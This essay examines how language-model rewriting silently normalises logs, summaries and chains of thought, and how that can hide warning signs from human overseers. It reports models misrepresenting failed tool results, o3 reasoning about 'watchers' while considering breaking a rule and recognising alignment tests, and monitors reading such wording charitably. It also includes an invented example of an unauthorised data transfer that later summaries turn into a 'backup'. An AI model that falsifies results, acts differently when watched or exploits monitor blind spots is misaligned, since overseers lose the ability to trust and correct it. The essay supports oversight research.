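The first and last examples look like silent normalisation. The union leader's blunt speech became more formal, and Gemini supplied the "ne" that spoken French often omits. The Trudeau quotation resembles harmonisation by scribes, because several news outlets had already reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war. The change to the European Parliament's words turns a refusal to bargain into a judgement about Turkey's progress.

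The 12% covers all these faults together, so the rate of normalisation is unknown. The assistants were also answering questions from several web pages rather than summarising one document, which gave them more chances to mix things up. The broadcasters were not neutral either, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work.

The assistants may have improved since then. The share of answers in the BBC's tests with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in the second round. The first round mostly used paid versions and the second used free ones, so the comparison may understate the progress. The EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The 2026 tests by Full Fact and Huo examined false claims rather than quotations.

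### Findings without their limits

Scientific abstracts also contain awkward qualifications that limit a result to certain patients, doses or periods. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. One trial found that a weekly dose of dulaglutide improved blood-sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were receiving certain other treatments or none. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary left out the dose and the period and called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

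Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped the quantities and spoke of a whole group, used the present tense for a past result, or recommended an action. By this definition, 80 of their 100 medical abstracts had only narrow conclusions and 20 had at least one broad one. They also counted changes in both directions, which makes it possible to test whether the errors favour the broader form. These are the results for the newer models:

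| Model | Narrow made broad (of 80) | Broad made narrow (of 20) | Narrow made broad when told to avoid inaccuracies (of 80) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 (89%) | 2 (10%) | 73 (91%) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 (60%) | 3 (15%) | 61 (76%) |
| DeepSeek | 29 (36%) | 3 (15%) | 67 (84%) |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 (33%) | 5 (25%) | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 (28%) | 2 (10%) | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 (18%) | 3 (15%) | 8 (10%) |

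LLaMA and ChatGPT-4o were much more likely to broaden a narrow conclusion than to narrow a broad one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made both changes at almost the same rate, so its errors showed little bias in either direction. The middle column is imprecise because it covers only 20 broad abstracts, but the differences for the first two models are too large to be chance.

Many of these changes are minor. For example, one summary of a study on obesity surgery changed "was associated" to "is associated". Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that broad statements are sometimes justified and easier to understand. But when GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarised 100 full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high as in specialists' summaries of the same articles for NEJM Journal Watch.

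The same kind of change would matter in a log. "The agent failed to disable the alarm in two attempts last night" could become "the agent cannot disable the alarm", which turns two observations into a reassuring general claim. The handoff summary that turned one rejection into a standing requirement made a similar change.

Telling models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across the models tested with that prompt, whereas FaithConflict's instruction to report only what the document states usually helped. DeepSeek models responded in opposite ways to the two instructions, although the versions may have differed. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the increase in broad conclusions to telling somebody not to think of a pink elephant. A simpler explanation may be that the request for accuracy produced longer summaries, with more sentences that could count as broad,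 or that the models interpreted "accurate" as true of the world rather than true to the source. FaithConflict's wording left less room for that interpretation.

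## What happens to logs and reports that pass through several models?

Each time a model rewrites a record, unusual wording can disappear, and a later model that sees only the rewritten version can't restore it. In one experiment, a news story kept about a third of its details after copies of the same model had passed it on 100 times. Most of its quotations and expressions of doubt disappeared in the first few steps. Most of the loss was omission. In another test, some of the strongest models altered far more than they deleted when they edited documents repeatedly. Nobody has measured how many of those alterations were silent normalisation.

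### Records written by software and by models

Ordinary software writes part of the record of an AI agent's work. When the agent runs a command, the operating system can store the exact command, its output and the time. No language model is involved in this recording, so none can normalise it.

Models write the rest. An agent may keep progress notes, condense a long session into a handoff summary, and report to other agents. Another model may then turn all of this into an incident summary for a person. Silent normalisation can occur in any of these texts.

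Even a perfect software log records only what the agent did. If an agent reads "biling-db-2" in its instructions and types "billing-db-2" in a command, the log will correctly show a connection to "billing-db-2". An investigator would need the original instructions as well as the log to discover the change.

### One event on its way to an overseer

In the invented example of the overnight server log, a single model stood between the log and the engineer. With more models involved, the same event might reach the engineer like this:

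| Text | Writer | Wording | Change from the previous text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log | Software | 02:14, copied 9,400 GB, biling-db-2 to outside address, address not on approved list | – |
| Progress note | Agent | "Copied 9,400 GB from biling-db-2 to an outside address, which may not be approved" | Weaker claim about approval |
| Condensed history | Agent | "Copied 9,400 GB from billing-db-2 to an outside address, which may not be approved" | Silent normalisation of the name |
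| Report to a coordinating agent | Agent | "Copied 9.4 GB from billing-db-2 to an outside address" | Silent normalisation of the amount, and omission of the doubt about approval |
| Incident summary | Second model | "Backed up 9.4 GB from billing-db-2" | Omission of the outside address, and invention of a backup |

The second model copied the name and the amount as it received them, and both are wrong. Someone who compared the incident summary with the report sent to the coordinating agent would notice the missing address but would have no reason to doubt the name or the amount. To find those errors, they would have to check the raw log.

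### What record-keeping law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow "the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people monitor the system in use and identify situations in which it may pose a risk. For certain biometric systems, the logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the database that the system searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

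These requirements do not apply yet. The EU postponed them through an amending law that, according to the law firm Cooley, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. An agent that looks after an ordinary company's servers may fall outside both groups.

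A model-written summary would probably not satisfy Article 12 on its own. The article doesn't mention summaries, but "automatic recording of events" most naturally means a record that the system makes as each event happens. An organisation could still produce a summary alongside the log, and Article 12 doesn't require an overseer to read the log rather than the summary.

The summary may also be kept longer than the log. Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the text in RGPD's *Article 19*, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Other laws can change that period. If an organisation deletes its bulky logs as soon as it is allowed to but keeps the short reports, it will have only model-written accounts of older events.

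*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs are insufficient for a different reason. Many serious failures come from confusion about who had delegated what and who was supposed to check it, which a list of tool calls may not show. The paper proposes recording changes of authority, when a person exercised oversight, and who owned the final decision. This would help an investigator, but if a model filled in these fields, it could normalise their wording too.

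### How small losses add up

Suppose that an odd phrase survives each rewriting with probability s, and that the steps are independent. Then:

P(the phrase survives n steps) = sⁿ

The table shows the results for an illustrative value, s = 0.98. This loss of 2% per step is close to the rate of unsupported restrictions in agents' handoff summaries.

| Rewritings | One odd phrase survives | Ten odd phrases all survive |
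|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 98% | 82% |
| 4 | 92% | 45% |
| 20 | 67% | 2% |
| 100 | 13% | Close to 0% |

Few reports pass through 20 separate systems, but an agent on a very long job could summarise its own history 20 times. For a phrase to have a 99% chance of surviving 20 steps, the chance of losing it at each step must be no more than about 1 in 2,000.

The formula applies the same survival rate to every phrase and every step, which is unrealistic. Suppose instead that half of the phrases never change and the other half survive each step with probability 0.96. The average after one step is still 98%. After 20 steps it is 72%, slightly better than the formula predicts, but only 44% of the vulnerable phrases remain. If odd phrases are the vulnerable ones, an average survival rate will overstate how well the record preserves them.

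### Why a chain may drift towards the expected wording

The survival formula doesn't show what replaces a lost phrase. Tom Griffiths and Michael Kalish studied a similar problem in the evolution of language, where each generation learns from the one before. In their 2007 model of iterated learning, a learner hears some speech and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible language. The learner then picks a language at random, in proportion to these probabilities, and speaks it to the next learner.

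Griffiths and Kalish proved that such a chain eventually forgets where it started. In the long run, the probability of finding a given language in the chain equals its prior probability, which is how likely the learners thought it before they heard anything. To see why, let h be one learner's language, d the speech it produces and h′ the next learner's language. If h already follows the prior, then adding up all the possibilities for h and d gives:

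Σ P(h) × P(d | h) × P(h′ | d) = Σ P(d) × P(h′ | d) = P(h′)

So h′ also follows the prior, and further steps leave the distribution unchanged. If every language has some chance of eventually turning into every other, chains that start from a different distribution also converge to the prior.

The same reasoning applies to a relay chain of models, in which each model works only from the previous model's output. Suppose that the models choose between "biling" and "billing", give "biling" a prior probability of 1%, and preserve it with probability 0.98 at each step. For the prior to stay stable, "billing" must also turn into "biling" about once in 5,000 steps. Of the chains that start with "biling", 67% still have it after 20 steps, 14% after 100 and 3% after 200. The share approaches 1%, as it does in chains that start with "billing", so the final text eventually contains almost no information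 about which name was in the log.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- All the learners have the same prior.
- Each learner sees only what the previous one produced.
- The learners are right about how speech varies for a given language.
- They pick a language in proportion to its probability, rather than always taking the most probable one.

An organisation that uses one model for every step nearly meets the first assumption, and the second holds if no step has access to the raw log. The other two are more doubtful for language models. A model that always wrote the most likely wording might keep "biling" at every step if the evidence for it was strong enough, or lose it at the first step if not.

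The chain also drifts only if the learners have some doubt about what they heard. If a model treats typed text as exact, its prior has no effect, and an odd word can survive indefinitely. The near-perfect copies of random strings described earlier suggest that strong models can do this when the task is plain copying. Summaries and rewrites depend much more on the model's judgement, so the proof is more relevant to them.

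### Telephone games with language models

Several teams have tested chains in which language models pass a text from one to the next. Perez and colleagues' *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) gave one model a human-written text, then gave each later model the previous one's output. It tested whether biases that are undetectable in a single step build up over many. It also looked for "attractors", stable forms towards which different starting texts converge. In Griffiths and Kalish's model, the attractors are the languages with the highest prior probability.

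In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), Mohamed and colleagues mainly translated texts through other languages and back, then compared the results with the originals. Longer chains distorted the text more, and adding languages or models often did too. The choice of languages also affected the distortion. These results don't support the hope that using different models in a chain would cancel out each model's errors. Independent copies of a text can preserve wording that one copyist changes, but each model in a chain inherits the changes made by all the models before it.

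Instructions can also affect how accurately models relay messages. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) objects that an earlier experiment told models to relay messages "as accurately as possible", which could make them look more reliable than they are by default. The objection is reasonable for a study of models' natural tendencies. But an organisation that relies on a relay chain can give the same instruction, so testing models with it may be more realistic for oversight.

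Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) report the most detailed of these experiments in *Lost Before Translation*. At each step, they told one model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to share "the important parts" of a text with the next AI agent, which is a looser task than copying it accurately. They ran each text through 100 steps, repeated every chain 100 times, and finally had the model prepare the text for a human reader.

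The first study followed 26 details in a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. On average, 8.8 details (34%) survived, and the story shrank to about 50 words. The city's name always survived. Half of the chains lost their hedges, such as "likely to increase", within one step, and quotations lasted only slightly longer. Preparing the text for a human reader restored almost none of what had been lost.

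Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the texts hardly changed. Some details evidently disappeared almost at once, while others lasted. With a constant survival rate, the losses would have continued, so if a third of the details were left after 20 steps, fewer than 1% would remain after 100.

Ghafouri and Ferrara describe this as compression, because the model deleted details rather than replacing them with generic ones. The deletions were consistent with the instruction, which asked only for the important parts, but deleting a hedge can change a claim. If the councilman's warning that costs were "likely to increase" becomes a statement that they will increase, the text presents a prediction as a fact. The researchers call this "certainty inflation", though in this study they inferred it from the missing hedges and did not measure how certain the final texts sounded.

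### Towards moderate confidence

The second study did measure certainty, and found that cautious texts became more assertive and assertive texts became less so. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and weight, from a "tentative observation" to a "mathematical fact", and scored the assertiveness of each from 0 to 10. The scores started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps, they had converged on about 4.4, and the gap between the highest and lowest had fallen from 4.81 points to 0.60. The two most cautious texts gained 1.70 points on average, while the three most assertive lost 2.27.

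This is the best evidence so far that a chain of models can replace a source's position with the model's own default, as Griffiths and Kalish's result would predict. It resembles silent normalisation more than the first study does, because the models added caution to some texts and removed it from others. But all ten texts were about sweeteners, so the score of 4.4 may be specific to claims on that subject, and an account of a server failure might settle at a different score.

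For an overseer, a toned-down warning is probably more dangerous than a lost hedge. If "certainly unauthorised" in an agent's first note about a transfer becomes "appears to be unauthorised" in the final report, the engineer who reads the report may put off investigating until Monday.

In another study, a balanced text about data privacy with three points of view went through the same process. On average, fewer than one of the three survived. The model tended to turn disagreements between people into abstract frameworks, and only 59% of the final texts still acknowledged that every option had drawbacks. If a model rewrote an account of a dispute between two agents in this way, it could remove the fact that one of them had objected.

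In a study of emotional posts about changing jobs, the intended audience affected how well the original emotion was preserved. A language model judged which emotion was strongest in each text. After 100 steps between AI agents, 96% of the anxious posts still counted as anxious and 94% of the angry ones as angry. When the model then rewrote them for a human reader, those figures dropped to 27% and 59%, and most of the posts that changed had become hopeful. Each emotion had only one source post, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But models also prepare incident summaries for human readers, and a test that stops at the last exchange between agents would miss any change made in that final rewrite.

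### What readers noticed

Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people for each study and showed them either the original texts or the final versions. Readers of the original library story answered an average of 3.24 of four factual questions correctly, compared with 1.69 for readers of the final version. (A table in the paper lists the first score as 3.49, but the percentages in the text fit 3.24.) Most readers of the final version still knew how much the city would invest, but only 2% knew how many jobs the plan would create, and 1% could identify the councilman who had voted against it.

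Readers partly noticed the loss. They rated the final story as less informative, and the final version of the privacy text as less fair to different perspectives. With the sweetener texts, however, they trusted the final versions more:

| Rating (1–7) | Original | After 100 steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hedged text: credible | 3.78 | 4.42 |
| Hedged text: appropriate level of confidence | 3.72 | 4.74 |
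| Assertive text: credible | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Assertive text: appropriate level of confidence | 3.65 | 4.41 |

The result suggests that people who see only the final version can't be relied on to notice that its level of confidence has changed. An engineer who receives a calm, reasonable report has no particular reason to ask whether the first version was more alarming. The result doesn't show that people generally prefer text that has passed through many models, because the originals were deliberately extreme, and a reader may well find moderate wording more credible than a claim of "biological certainty".

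### Twenty rounds of editing

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested models on tasks closer to office work. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. A model makes an edit, then reverses it in a separate session. For instance, it splits an organisation's accounts into one file per type of expense, then merges the files back into a single list in date order. A perfect model would return the original document, so the researchers could measure errors without writing a correct answer for every edit.

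Each test ran for ten round trips, or 20 edits, and the model always started from its own latest version. After each round trip, a program written for that field compared the content with the original and scored it from 0 to 100.

None of the 19 models kept its documents intact, and they lost about half of the content on average. The three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) lost about 25%. Python code was the only field in which most models scored at least 98. Gemini scored that high in 11 of the 52 fields.

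The table compares the scores with what they would have been if every round trip had done the same proportional damage as the first.

| Model | Score after one round trip | Expected after ten at a constant rate | Measured after ten |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 55 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 56 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 39 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 41 | 48.3 |

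All five did better than the constant rate predicts, so the survival formula would have been too pessimistic. This may be partly because most documents had fewer than ten different edits, so the test repeated some. When Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 repeat a single edit ten times, it scored about 87, compared with 67 for a mixture of edits. A model seems to settle into a fairly stable version of the document when the task stays the same, and to make new errors when the task changes.

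The table also shows that a short test doesn't reliably predict how models will do on a long job. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 had almost the same score after one round trip, but their scores were about 16 points apart after ten.

Longer documents were damaged more. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Removing irrelevant files from the model's input raised its score in the main test from 71.5 to 77.8. An agent's working record is often long and full of irrelevant material, so both results suggest that condensed histories are prone to similar damage.

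The four models tested with tools for running code and editing files scored about 6 points lower on average than they did without them. With the tools, they often rewrote whole files instead of using code to change only the relevant part. Rewriting a whole file can corrupt any line in it, including lines that nobody asked the model to change.

After the paper attracted attention, its authors clarified their findings in Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human supervision, and report losses of roughly 19–34% for strong models and under 1% on average for Python. They add that commercial systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks and specialised tools, which their own simple tool-use set-up does not represent.

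These limits on the experiment are fair, but the clarification doesn't measure how much the additional checks help, so it shows only that the 25% should not be read as a forecast for a well-designed product. Newer models will probably also do better. GPT-4o scored 14.7, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o, scored 71.5.

### How much of the damage was normalisation?

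Laban and colleagues divided the damage into deletion, where parts of the document were missing, and corruption, where parts were present but wrong. Deletion accounted for 70–73% of the damage in the two weakest models, but 22–27% in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, where about three-quarters was corruption. This matters for oversight because a reader may notice that a document has become shorter, but would have to compare it carefully with the original to find altered content.

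Corruption covers much more than silent normalisation. A second analysis sorted individual failures by type and counted invented content, arithmetic mistakes, duplicated passages, reordering and broken formatting as corruption. It had no category for replacing unusual content with more ordinary content. The three-quarters figure is therefore closer to an upper limit on normalisation in the Claude models than an estimate of it.

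The pattern of losses suggests that normalisation's true share of the damage is much smaller. About 80% or more of the damage came from sudden failures, in which a document lost at least 10 points in one round trip, whereas normalising an occasional odd word should lose only a few points at a time. For the three best models, smaller losses added up to only about 3 to 6 points per document over the whole test. If single-word changes cause only small losses, normalisation can't account for more than that.

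This estimate could be too low for two reasons. Changing one number can lower the score by many points, as in the researchers' example of a recipe in which 200 grams of butter becomes 800. The scoring programs also ignore differences that don't affect the meaning, such as writing 0.2 kilograms instead of 200 grams, and some may ignore spelling corrections too, so one letter in a server name could change without affecting the score.

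GPT-5.2 tended to score higher in fields with repetitive, highly structured documents and lower in fields with a rich vocabulary that rarely repeats, which suggests that unusual wording may play a part. But the fields also differ in how common they are in training data and in how hard the edits are, so vocabulary may not be the cause. The pattern is also almost the reverse of the one in Wen and colleagues' copying test, where repetition made models lose their place.

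Researchers could settle the question by planting odd names and figures in these documents, as in the test proposed earlier for copied logs, and counting how many were unchanged after 20 edits.

Having another model judge the result would not be a good substitute for such a count. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how closely edited documents matched the originals. On documents of roughly the right length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the programs' scores. Language-model judges tended to be too generous, because a document with a serious error can look much like the original.

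### When a tool returns something unexpected

An error can enter the chain at the first step, if an agent misreports what a tool returned. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, includes "Misrepresenting tool results" among its case studies of behaviours of interest. According to an Anthropic report on the same model, quoted by the news site Upstox, Opus 4.6, like other recent models, sometimes shows "locally deceptive behavior" in difficult agent tasks, such as "falsifying the results of tools that fail or produce ...".

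The passage doesn't give a rate or specify what the model reported instead. If a search returns an error and the agent reports a normal result, the change has the same form as silent normalisation. Anthropic describes the behaviour as deceptive, which puts it in a different category, but the next agent in the chain receives an ordinary-looking result either way. An investigator can find the discrepancy only if software stored the tool's actual response.

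## Can normalisation hide warning signs in a model's written reasoning?

Normalisation could hide warning signs, but nobody seems to have measured how often it does. Some models write parts of their reasoning in strange words, and a few of those words refer to being watched or graded, which an overseer would want to know. A summary that replaced such a word with an ordinary one would hide this, and a monitor that took the word in its usual sense would miss it. But monitors probably miss more because models don't write down everything that influences them than because of normalisation.

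### Strange words in o3's reasoning

OpenAI released the reasoning model o3 in April 2025. Its raw chain of thought often contains words such as "disclaim", "illusions", "vantage" and "marinade" where they make no sense in ordinary English. The word "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in its reasoning about one set of difficult science questions as in web text. Other passages are odd but readable. A version of o3 wrote "They can inspect vantage of conversation" while considering whether anyone would notice it breaking a rule.

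That quotation comes from OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), co-written with a researcher at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The post examines o3 during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes whatever it did in the successful attempts more likely. "Metagaming" here means reasoning about how somebody might grade or oversee the model, beyond the task's own scenario. It became more common as training went on. In tests of o3's behaviour, the share of answers in which it recognised that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

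The vocabulary for this subject changed too. "Watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare early in training but became more frequent, and a growing share of their uses referred to something outside the story, such as a person or program that might be checking the model. OpenAI needed extensive manual review to find these terms, whereas words like "disclaim" and "illusions" were easier to identify.

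A reader is more likely to normalise "scoreboard" than "marinade", because the ordinary meaning of "scoreboard" could fit the context. One of the tests was a repeated game, which could have a scoreboard. Another involved logs, which an aggregator might collect. The ordinary reading would have been right more often early in training than late, so a reader used to an early version of the model could misread the later one.

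Names can shift in meaning as well. In five of the tests, the model wrote "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation (Redwood Research), more often than "OpenAI", usually in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. METR noticed that GPT-5 sometimes wrongly attributed an evaluation to other organisations, such as Redwood Research. OpenAI comments that this may not have been a mistake, because the model seems to use the name for "nearly anything AI Safety or evaluation related". A summary that expanded "Redwood" to "Redwood Research" would seem to clarify the text, but it could lead the overseer to think, wrongly, that the model believed the test came from that organisation.

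### Mixed scripts and newer models

Some models also switch languages in the middle of their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports Apollo's finding that 0.55% of this coding model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The measure doesn't count switches to languages written in Latin script, such as French or German.

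According to Apollo, the foreign words often fitted the meaning of the surrounding English, but they were more frequent when the reasoning had deteriorated into repetitive loops. An accurate English translation would therefore keep the content but remove a sign that something was going wrong.

It is unclear how common the odd vocabulary is in later models. Excerpts that METR published from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contain some of o3's strange words, and GPT-5 sometimes wrote stray quotation marks where a word should have been. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B did not use the odd vocabulary. People who have read a lot of reasoning from Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen models mostly describe it as much closer to ordinary English. One exception is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning without first imitating examples. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026)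 notes that its reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and has more control over what it writes there. The overview gives no figures for odd words or mixed scripts, which are a separate problem.

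OpenAI says it has seen no evidence of steganography, the concealing of a message in ordinary-looking text. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* objects that claims that Astra cannot do this are unjustified. If OpenAI is right, the main difficulty with Astra is what its reasoning leaves out, and there may be less odd wording to normalise.

### Do the words mean anything?

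A summary that drops "marinade" loses no content if the word is noise, but researchers who have read many of these transcripts disagree about how much of the vocabulary is noise.

o3's repetitive loops are the best evidence that some of its unusual vocabulary contributes nothing to its reasoning. One researcher gave o3 a string of its own favourite words and asked it to think until it had worked out what they meant. It counted letters, tried synonyms and shifted the alphabet. Then it began repeating the same words itself, more than a dozen times in one stretch, without remarking on the resemblance. Training could produce this habit by accident, because when a long attempt succeeds, reinforcement learning can strengthen everything in it, including words that contributed nothing. Models from other developers do at least as well as o3 with much plainer reasoning, so the vocabulary can't be necessary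 for good performance.

On the other hand, some of the words fit their context. Phrases beginning "disclaim illusions of" often make rough sense, and o3 sometimes used "overshadow" consistently as a noun. The rates also vary by type of task. The shift in "watchers" is stronger evidence, because we wouldn't expect pure filler to refer to oversight more and more often.

Both sides have weak points. A model's failure to explain a word doesn't prove that the word is meaningless, since models are poor at explaining their own output. In Cetoli's experiment, for example, some models invented reasons for words that the software had inserted. The comparison with other developers is hard to interpret, because outsiders mostly don't know whether those companies trained their models to write readable reasoning. But if someone attributes every readable chain of thought to such training without evidence,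 their view can't be tested.

Transcripts from before o3's safety training already use "watchers" and "Redwood" in their new senses, but extreme repetition is much rarer in them. The safety training, which included example reasoning for o3 to imitate, seems to have caused most of the loops. The loops are therefore probably noise, but at least some of the shifted meanings are real. People on both sides accept that many other uses fall somewhere in between.

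A more direct test would be to delete or replace the odd words in a chain of thought, let the model continue, and see whether its answers change. Outsiders can't do this with o3 because they can't see its raw reasoning, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B doesn't use these odd words. The test would also show only whether the words help the model, and an overseer can learn something even from words that don't, such as a sudden run of nonsense.

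| Kind of oddity | Example | What a reader loses by normalising it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word with a new meaning | "watchers" for whoever may be checking the model | The reference to oversight |
| Name with a broad meaning | "Redwood" for almost anything to do with testing | The vagueness, which the reader may replace with a false belief about who ran the test |
| Foreign word in an English sentence | A word in a non-Latin script | The language mixing, a possible sign of deteriorating reasoning |
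| Apparent filler | A string of words such as "marinade" and "illusions" | Probably no content, but again a sign of deterioration |

### Summaries in place of raw reasoning

Many products show users a summary instead of the raw chain of thought. OpenAI has suggested a separate "summarizer or sanitizer", which would produce this kind of text. The user post *Raw chain-of-thought information disclosure vulnerability* complains that Google replaced Gemini's detailed thinking text with a summary.

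The developers still read the raw version. OpenAI says it monitors the full record of Astra's work inside the company, including the chain of thought, and runs a parallel system on all outside use that involves tools. Some outside evaluators also have access. *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with the Apollo researcher Bronson Schoen, introduces him as someone who has read more raw reasoning than almost anyone.

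A faulty summary would therefore affect customers who run agents on a commercial model, and journalists and researchers without special access, but not OpenAI's own monitors. The engineer in the overnight example might compare the agent's summarised reasoning with the raw log and find no conflict, because the log records only what the agent did, not whether it was worried about "watchers". With an open model, the engineer could read the reasoning in full.

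No published study seems to have compared raw reasoning with its summary and counted how many odd terms survive. An informal experiment with o3 shows why such a comparison would be useful. A user asked for a sudoku puzzle and inserted nonsense into the request, including the words "renounce sauce renounce visions". According to the displayed reasoning, the user had mentioned "renouncing references" and might want no sources. "Sauce" is internet slang for "source", so "renounce sauce" could plausibly have become "renouncing references".

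This looks like silent normalisation, since a reader of the displayed text would never guess that the user had written "sauce". But the user pointed out that they saw only a summary, so either o3 changed the word while reasoning or the summarising step changed it afterwards. These call for different responses, because in the first case the summary accurately shows o3's mistake, while in the second it shows a mistake o3 never made.

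A developer could easily settle such questions by taking raw transcripts in which "watchers" refers to oversight, producing the usual summaries, and counting how many keep the word, explain it, replace it with something ordinary or leave it out. Omission may well be the most common result, as it was when Gemini relayed a news story, but an overseer would miss the warning sign whether the summary replaced the word or left it out.

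### Monitors that read charitably

A monitor can mistake unusual wording for something ordinary, though this isn't silent normalisation in the strict sense because the monitor returns a verdict rather than a copy of the text. If it takes "the watchers will see this" to be about characters in the task's story, it will judge the passage harmless, and an overseer who sees only the verdict won't know that the phrase needed interpreting.

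Researchers could test for this by giving a monitor two versions of the same reasoning, one with the odd words and one with plain equivalents, and comparing how often it flags each. No published study seems to have done so, and the existing evidence is indirect.

In the study of metagaming, one automated grader looked for metagaming in general and another looked for recognition of alignment tests. Recognising an alignment test counts as metagaming, so the general grader should have flagged everything the narrower one did. In a small share of cases it didn't, and OpenAI attributes this to ambiguous wording. For example, in "Historically tasks of this game revolve around ethical decision", the word "game" could mean the game in the story or the test itself.

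OpenAI also searched for metagaming in ordinary use, and confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled staff conversations with the coding tool Codex and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns. People reviewed only the passages that an automated search had flagged, which makes these low rates less reassuring. If the search took "watchers" in its ordinary sense, it missed passages that used the word differently, and the true rates are higher.

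In another informal test, a user put o3's own favourite words into a request for a puzzle. The model commented on other random words in its displayed reasoning, but not on these. A second user who tried the same prompts got a much less clear result, and chatbots have good reason to ignore stray text. This is too little evidence to show that models overlook their own odd vocabulary. METR suspected GPT-5.6 Sol of summarising other agents' behaviour too charitably. That case is more substantial evidence of generous reading, but it didn't involve strange words.

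OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives stronger evidence that monitors cope well overall. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour that matter to the overseer. Its 13 evaluations use 24 test environments. Some change one thing in the environment and test whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify which one the model followed. In the rest, the monitor has to predict a measurable fact, such as whether the model cheated.

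In almost every setting, monitoring the reasoning was substantially more effective than monitoring only actions and final answers. Larger monitors generally did better, and so did reasoning monitors that thought for longer. For o4-mini, the extra thinking helped more when the monitor could see the chain of thought. A strong monitor may therefore be able to work out from context what "watchers" means.

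The study also tested follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" on four OpenAI models, including o3. The questions helped monitors most when they could read the reasoning behind the reply, and less when they had only the reply. This is another reason to prefer raw reasoning to a model's own account of it.

But these results are averages, and a rare word with a shifted meaning would hardly affect them. Repetition doesn't necessarily help the monitor. A monitor that misses one of five differently worded warning signs may catch another, but if the chain of thought uses "watchers" five times, a monitor that misunderstands the word will probably do so every time.

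### What the visible answer leaves out

Two studies from 2026 compare hidden reasoning with the text a user sees. Young gave 12 open models 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young searched the reasoning and the visible answer from these cases separately for words related to the hint.

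| Where words related to the hint appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |

The share of cases with hint-related words only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. It also varied with the type of hint. Models that followed a professor's opinion mentioned it in both the reasoning and the answer in 58.8% of cases, but they were much less open about using information they shouldn't have had.

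The 55.4% figure is approximate. The search terms included common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear by chance and are more likely to do so in a long chain of thought than in a short answer. Some models may also have chosen the wrong answer for reasons unrelated to the hint. Young acknowledges that a keyword search can also miss paraphrases, and that the overall effect of better detection is uncertain.

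Even an exact figure would not measure how often models normalise wording, because an answer isn't supposed to copy the reasoning, and a hint missing from it is an omission at most. The method also can't detect odd vocabulary, because it searches for a fixed list of ordinary words. For example, if a model always called the professor by an unusual name, the method would count it as never having mentioned him.

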